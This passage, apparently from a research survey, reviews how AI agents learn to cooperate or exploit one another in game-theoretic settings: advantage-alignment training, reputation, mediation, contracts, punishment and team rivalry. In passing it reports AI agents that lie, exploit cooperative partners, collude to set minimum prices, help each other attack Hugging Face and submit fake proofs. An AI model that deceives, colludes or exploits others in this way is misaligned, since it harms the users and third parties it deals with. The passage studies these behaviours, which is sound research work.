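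The term in square brackets adds up the agent's past advantages, with a discount γ that gives recent ones more weight. A₂(t) is the partner's current advantage, and β scales the whole added term. Training favours actions that benefit the partner if the match has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

The table gives an example of how cooperation in the second round is evaluated during training, for two agents that cooperate at random half the time in the standard game, with γ = 0.9 and β = 2.

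| First round (agent, partner) | Agent's advantage in first round | Cooperating now, ordinary advantage | Cooperating now, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| C, D | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.93 |
| D, C | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.93 |
| D, D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.31 |

Ordinary training discourages cooperation in every row. Adding the extra term encourages cooperation after the partner has cooperated and discourages it after the partner has defected, which is tit-for-tat. At β = 1 the term would be too weak, and the figure in the first row would still be slightly negative. The term is zero in the first round because there are no earlier moves, so cooperating in that round becomes attractive only once the partner has learned to reciprocate.

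Small neural networks trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, they also cooperated with an unconditional cooperator and resisted a permanent defector. However, Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection. The method can steer agents away from defection while they are still learning, but it has no effect on a pair that has already settled into mutual defection.

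Piche and colleagues adapted the method to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. Where there are two figures, the trained agent's comes first.

| Trained on | With a copy of itself | With a cooperator trained on the sum | With a selfishly trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
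| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 44.9, 37.1 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Advantage alignment resists exploiters well. Against a greedy partner, its agents scored only 1.3 points less than fully greedy agents would have. A new selfish agent trained against fixed advantage-alignment agents learned to cooperate because that was its most profitable response. The same selfish training against GPT-OSS-120B had produced an agent that lied.

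The agents were less reliable at avoiding exploitation of cooperators, who earned 37.1 points with them instead of 49.9. Much of this shortfall may come from failed training runs. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and if the other six had cooperated perfectly, the cooperators would have averaged about 42. An average across such different runs doesn't describe any actual agent, and a company that deployed one of the two greedy agents would be deploying one that exploits cooperators.

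In the second bargaining game, which has three kinds of items and no messages, the advantage-alignment agents earned 134 points against an unconditional cooperator, which earned 102.7. Full cooperation would have given each about 128, so the agents profited from a partner that never retaliated. This is to be expected of a method derived from self-interest, because its agents reciprocate only because reciprocity influences partners that learn, and a partner that never changes can't be influenced. If such an agent does cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma, it may never have learned that defecting would go unpunished.

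The method also needs careful tuning. If β is too small, the agents turn greedy. If it is too large, an agent can increase the extra term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues chose a different β for each game. When they applied their Trust-and-Split settings to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

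### Unfamiliar partners and games

In self-play, an agent trains only with versions of itself, so it meets a narrow range of partners. Piche and colleagues widened that range by drawing half of the training partners from a store of the agent's earlier versions. Without these, cooperation collapsed in the game with three kinds of items. Agents trained with the store but without the alignment term always became greedy. Earlier versions of one model are also still similar to each other. The outside partners in the tests were mostly simple cooperators, consistently greedy agents and a selfish learner. They did not include an extortioner or a Machiavellian agent that builds trust over nine rounds and breaks it in the tenth.

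Training also requires the partner's advantages, although the finished agent doesn't use them. A company could supply them for its own agents or simulated ones, but not for a competitor's agent whose payoffs it can't observe.

Duque and colleagues also tested a game with more than two players, Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples that regrow only near other apples. Five copies of a trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is the score of an agent trained as an exploiter, the advantage-alignment agents scored 1.63, selfishly trained agents 0.94 and agents trained on summed rewards 0.39. This is the best evidence that advantage alignment can protect a group, but the scores come from the best of ten training runs.

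Larger groups raise a further problem because the formula does not identify which agent caused a loss. In the version given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the agent's past advantages multiply the current advantage of each other agent. After the agent loses to one exploiter, training therefore discourages actions that benefit any other agent, including partners that cooperated throughout.

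There is even less evidence of transfer to other games. Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game. They also tried the simplest alternative to training, prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. The prompt worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games, where the model has to work out what counts as a defection.

Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other games with simple payoff tables, and some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the models had learned a general principle. The objection is fair, because a model could pass by recognising the format and repeating the move it had learned, without having learned why exploiting a cooperator is wrong.

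Findings from one game may not transfer to another, even when the two share a payoff structure. Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering with Wolfpack, in which two agents hunt prey and both earn a reward if they are close together when it is caught. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas when reduced to a payoff table, but one change to the set-up made agents more likely to learn to cooperate in Gathering and less likely to in Wolfpack.

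## Tests of incentive designs that protect cooperative partners

A marketplace operator can't retrain other companies' agents, but it can change the rules under which they interact. Tewolde and colleagues compare four such changes: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Each is a cooperation mechanism, an addition to a game that can make cooperation serve an agent's self-interest. By their definition, a mechanism must leave every agent all its original options and add no points from outside, which excludes banning defection or subsidizing cooperation. Cheap talk also doesn't qualify, because defection remains the dominant choice however much the agents talk.

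### Repetition and reputation

Repeating the game lets a partner retaliate against defection, which can sustain cooperation under the standard payoffs when the continuation probability δ is at least 1/2. This needs no outside authority, but it requires agents to keep the same partners, because an agent that can defect and then find a new partner avoids retaliation.

Reputation is meant to deter defection when partners change every round, by letting each player see how the other treated earlier partners. If all future partners respond to a defection as a grim trigger player would, by never cooperating with the defector again, the defector loses as much as they would with one permanent partner who did the same.

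The records protect cooperative partners only if someone keeps them accurately. Suppose an agent can drop its record and return under a new name for a fee of c points, and others cooperate with newcomers. An agent that defects and changes its name every round earns 3 − c points per round, while one that always cooperates earns 2. The records therefore deter this strategy only if the fee is more than 1 point, and honest newcomers face the same fee.

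### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that can move on the agents' behalf. Each agent either chooses its own move or delegates the choice to the mediator, and all agents know in advance what the mediator will do in each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows the agent's points.

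| Agent's choice | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns an agent less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner delegates too. The agent doesn't have to trust its partner, because it gets at least 1 point by delegating, but it has to trust the mediator and give up control of its move.

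Mediation protects agents that delegate, but the last column shows that it exploits an unconditional cooperator that doesn't. The mediator sees who delegated but not how the other agent will move, so it defects even on a partner that cooperates directly.

### Payment contracts

A contract moves points between the agents depending on what they do. For example, both agents might accept a contract that requires a defector to give its partner 2 points. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 points, gives away 2 and keeps 1, while its partner ends with 2 instead of nothing. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

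| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now earns 2 points whatever the partner does, and defection earns 1. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation dominant, but a payment of 2 also fully compensates a betrayed partner.

Such a contract, once in force, can restrain a psychopathy-like agent even though the threat of retaliation in repeated play has no effect on it, because the contract removes the immediate gain from defecting. But the agent has to accept the contract first, and it might refuse one that rules out the 3-point outcome.

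Contracts depend on enforcement. Suppose an enforcer catches a defector with probability e and wrongly charges a cooperator with probability f, and the payment is t points. Defecting gains 1 point and raises the agent's expected payment by t(e − f), so cooperation is the better choice only if

t(e − f) > 1.

If the enforcer catches 60% of defectors and wrongly charges 10% of cooperators, the payment has to exceed 2 points. If it charges cooperators as often as defectors, no payment is large enough. ContractSim had no enforcer, and its agents often broke their contracts.

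### Why bad equilibria survive

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. If some combination of actions in a one-shot game would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of that game does, then mediation or contracts can let the players get those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition or reputation can do the same if δ is high enough. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so it can't depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

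The proof uses variants of grim trigger. With mediation, for example, all agents delegate to a mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates, and they return to the original equilibrium if the vote selects any other mediator. Reputation needs a more careful rule, in which every agent starts with a "good" label and loses it permanently by defecting when all its partners are good. An agent that defects on a "bad" partner keeps its label. To apply this rule, agents have to know whom their partner faced in the past and what those players had done before.

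The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Under repetition or reputation, an agent gains nothing by cooperating if everyone else always defects. If only one agent delegates, the mediator defects on its behalf. If one player will reject a contract that needs everyone's consent, another player's acceptance has no effect. The outcome therefore depends on what the agents expect of each other, which a proof can't determine.

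### Six models in four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested which outcome occurs in practice, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points. Under repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. The researchers tried every combination of models three times, except under reputation, where partners had to vary. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

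The four games were the standard prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both reach 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money in the other's business, and at the same time the other decides whether to share the returns.

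The next table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The last column shows the average after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not calculated |
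| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it used reasoning. The mechanisms produced very different results, although they are equally capable under the theorem.

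The overall ranking is less secure than it appears from the averages because it rests on only four games. Repetition, mediation and contracts had similar results in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Most of the lead that contracts have over repetition comes from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In a group of three, retaliation also hurts members who are still contributing, while under a contract only the player who owes a payment has to pay.

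The trust game is also a poor measure of protection. If the first player invests, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whether the second shares the returns or keeps everything, so the average payoff reflects how often the first player invested but not how often the second exploited them.

Average earnings can also be high when individual shares are unequal. With contracts, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the same scale, more than it would have earned under universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its results varied widely between repetitions, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a design that raises total earnings can leave a cooperative participant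 worse off.

Most models could write workable rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, as did 94% in the public goods game. Since the agents needed only one good proposal, a single competent model could often set the rules for everyone.

Weaker models had more trouble using a mechanism well. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still randomised its move to "stay unpredictable". In the prisoner's dilemma with mediation, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points and Claude averaged 2.08. Claude could average more than 2 only if some partners cooperated when it, or a mediator acting for it, defected, which is the weakness of mediation described above.

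GPT-5.2 judged the models' written reasoning, and the most common reasons it identified for their choices were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium. Written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused a move, but these reasons fit the models' near-total defection without a mechanism. The mechanisms seem to have given self-interested agents a reason to cooperate, without making them care about their partners.

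### Selection for payoff

The selection process represents users switching to models that earn higher payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Cooperation rose or fell only because the models' shares changed.

Simple strategies show why the direction depended on the mechanism. In a single prisoner's dilemma with no mechanism, a defector is always 1 point ahead, so selection removes cooperators. In the experiment, GPT-4o cooperated most, earned least and died out. The other models then earned less too, because they had lost the partner they had been exploiting.

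With the mediator described above, if a share x of the population delegates and the rest defect, delegators earn 1 + x and defectors earn 1, so delegators do better whenever there are other delegators to meet. With the 2-point payment contract, cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 1, whatever the share of cooperators. But in repeated play at δ = 0.8, grim trigger players earn more than permanent defectors only if they make up more than a quarter of the population, so selection could also have favoured defection if the starting population had been less cooperative.

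Mediation also avoids the cycle in which unconditional cooperators spread among retaliators and allow defectors to return. Among delegators, an agent that cooperates without delegating earns 0 instead of 2, so selection removes such agents before they become common enough for defectors to exploit.

Selection can also reverse a model's apparent success. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began as the second-highest earner and finished as the second-lowest. A company that chose its agent from the initial results would have picked one that did well only while certain partners remained.

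### Why reputation did poorly

In the first round with reputation, when no agent had a record yet, every model except the Gemini models defected 50–100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Those defections then appeared in the agents' records, and other agents defected 80–100% of the time against an agent whose last move was a defection.

Surprisingly, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned reciprocity in the reputation condition, and 58% of it expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

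Retaliation can also damage the retaliator's reputation. Suppose an agent defects on a known exploiter. Its next partner sees a defection in its record and defects in turn, which gives that partner a bad record too. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, address this problem with simulated populations that adapt over time. They added an artificial agent with a fixed strategy and found that even limited contact with it led the population to recognise when a defection was justified, which increased cooperation. Their simulated players stand in for people, so the result may not carry over to language models.

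The language models cooperated less when they could see whom a partner had defected against, although this information should have solved the problem. They may handle long histories badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the visible history from three rounds to two raised average payoffs with both kinds of record. When agents saw only their partner's own record, the average payoff also fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9. A higher δ makes future gains matter more, so it should not reduce cooperation among players who weigh those gains.

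Reputation helped the models when they had less to gain by exploiting a partner. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating if they expect their partner to cooperate. The models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 without a mechanism and about 4.9 with reputation, more than with any other mechanism. Reputation records seem to have helped the models coordinate, but not enough to make them trust a partner who could profit by exploiting them.

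All of these records were true because the experimenters' software wrote them. A real system would also have to handle fake reviews and disputes about who defected first. The operator might improve on this design by publishing a simple label, such as "in good standing", based on a rule that excuses justified defections. The researchers left such designs for future work.

### Contracts between trained agents

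In the language-model experiment, the agents had to understand a contract from its description. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested whether agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize their own payoffs could learn to use contracts by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract, and any other can veto it. If all accept, the software changes their rewards automatically, so no agent can break the agreement.

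Their example is the standard prisoner's dilemma with 3 points subtracted from every payoff and a defector paying a cooperator 1.5 points. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while agents trained selfishly without contracts ended up defecting. Letting agents voluntarily reward each other did not help, because such gifts can't change a game's equilibria. A selfish agent has no reason to pay once its partner has cooperated.

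Contracts also helped in situations where retaliation would be difficult. In the game Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning earns nothing. A contract made the other agents pay whoever removed waste. In another game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars could pay them to let it through. The ambulance loses far more by waiting than the cars, which lose little, but it can return the favour only by paying.

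Agents found it harder to learn which contracts were worth signing. With four or eight agents in Cleanup, a standard learning algorithm performed poorly, apparently because the agents judged contracts before they had learned to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues split the training into two stages. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept. This usually matched or beat a central controller trained to maximise everyone's total reward. But the researchers designed each set of possible contracts by hand, so the agents only had to choose the size of a payment for an action the researchers had already identified as important.

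Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that if a single agent proposes the contract and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the players' total payoff. This result is stronger than the theorem about the four mechanisms, and it rules out universal defection as an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

The contract secures cooperation but can divide the gains unequally. In the standard game, an agent that rejects the contract can expect 1 point from mutual defection, so it has no reason to refuse a contract that gives it more. The proposer can therefore add a signing fee of almost 1 point. Both then cooperate, but the proposer ends with nearly 3 points and its partner with slightly more than 1. The proposer earns almost as much as it would by exploiting a cooperator, and it takes a larger share of the gains than any extortion strategy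 described earlier.

A system designer could cap the payments to prevent this, though Christoffersen and colleagues warn that a cap may reduce the total outcome. The designer could also let several agents make proposals, but then the paper's guarantee of the best total outcome no longer holds.

### Punishment and sanctioning institutions

The theorem-proving agents that objected to fake proofs had no way to penalise the colleagues who wrote them. Other experiments let agents punish each other, usually at a cost to the punisher. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between two groups, one of which allowed sanctions. Members of that group could spend 1 token either to take 3 tokens from another member or to give another member 1.

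Punishment creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits from deterring free-riders but each agent would prefer that others spend the tokens to do it. Each agent received 20 tokens, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it. If all seven are in the same group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4 compared with contributing them. If the other six each spend 1 token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, which is more than it gained. But if only five of them punish, it loses 15 and still comes out slightly ahead.

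The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment that used a similar design.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
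| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and all of these models did the reverse. Llama contributed as much as people did, with hardly any punishment, so it may have contributed by default. The experiment can't show how much the sanctions helped, because it had no version in which they were unavailable. Joining the group with sanctions wasn't enough to produce high contributions, since o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined it but contributed only about half its tokens. These models are now old, and newer ones may punish differently.

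*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a worse result in a public goods game. Adding costly punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size, and agents that contributed more were punished more. Revenge doesn't explain this pattern, although some human free-riders do take revenge on cooperators who punished them. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next, and where the pattern was strongest, it was already present in the first round. Renaming the sanction did not remove the pattern.

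In such a group, the power to punish makes cooperators worse off. Punishment also wastes resources, even when agents punish only defectors. At the rates in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. A payment contract avoids this waste because the points a defector loses go to the partner it harmed.

### Competition between groups

Some researchers think humans cooperate because of a combination of repeated interaction within groups and rivalry between groups. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea with three small models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one condition, six copies of a model all played each other as individuals. In another, the copies were split into two teams of three, and each played only members of the other team. In the third, they were also split into teams, but each played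 both teammates and rivals. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Individuals | Rival team only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combined condition produced the most cooperation in two of the three models. The third, Cogito, cooperated most when it met only rivals. It also understood the game less well than the others, judging by its answers to questions about the rules and its opponents.

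The difference in instructions alone could explain the increase in cooperation. The prompt told agents playing as individuals to seek the highest personal score, but told those in the combined condition to seek the highest personal and group scores. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the two players' combined total, so it directly serves the group goal. Each agent had two teammates and three rivals. If it always cooperated with teammates and never with rivals, and all matches were equally long, it would cooperate 40% of the time, close to the rates for Qwen3 and Phi-4. Both models did cooperate more within their teams, particularly Phi-4. Giving agents the same goal in every condition would separate the effect of rivalry from that of the instruction.

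The two models also cooperated more in the first rounds of the combined condition, when the prompt hid who the opponent was. Tonini and Galke see this as support for the theory. But the unknown opponent was a teammate in two cases out of five, so some of this cooperation could still come from favoring teammates.

Team rivalry gives agents no reason to spare a cooperative outsider. The agents that helped one another attack Hugging Face and the simulated vending-machine sellers that agreed on minimum prices cooperated at other people's expense in this way. To protect everyone in a market, an operator would therefore have to combine team incentives with a rule that also covers dealings between teams.

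### Obliging AI agents to cooperate

A regulator might require all AI agents to cooperate. Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated this policy in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. Groups of five play a public goods game in which each player contributes 1 unit or nothing and the pool grows by a factor r. The simulation replaces some of each player's neighbours with AI agents, while the remaining players evolve towards strategies that earn them more.

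Requiring the AI agents to cooperate did not make the other players cooperate. If N of a player's four neighbours contribute, the player earns r(N + 1)/5 − 1 by contributing and rN/5 by not contributing. The difference is

r/5 − 1,

which doesn't depend on N. Cooperative neighbours raise both payoffs equally, so contributing remains unprofitable unless r exceeds 5. The agents still added their own contributions to the pool, but selfish players took their share of it and gave nothing back.

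In repeated games, such a rule could do harm. If it turned retaliating agents into unconditional cooperators, it could push a market past the threshold (3/8 in the earlier example with grim trigger players) where constant defection yields the highest payoff.

Letting players control the agents around them worked no better. The players set the agents to cooperate and then defected themselves. The agents paid for their own contributions, so the players had no reason to limit those contributions.

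Only agents that copied the player changed its incentives. Suppose a share ρ of the four neighbours are AI agents that do whatever the player does. By contributing, the player also brings in 4ρ contributions from them, so it gains if

r(1 + 4ρ)/5 ≥ 1.

With no AI agents, r has to reach 5. If half of the neighbours copy the player, 1.67 is enough.

The study had no human participants and used no language models. Its players were probabilities of cooperating that changed through selection and mutation. Michigan State University's press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, nevertheless presents the result as AI agents overriding "natural human greed". The result depends on the game's payoffs, so it is reliable for agents that respond only to their payoffs but uncertain for people, who often cooperate for other reasons.

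Copying would also be harder in practice than in the simulation, where the agents choose at the same time as the player, yet their chance of cooperating always equals the player's. A real agent would have to predict the player's move or rely on the player's past behaviour. Copying past moves would be a form of tit-for-tat, and the agent would need to meet the same player again or see a truthful record of how that player had treated others.
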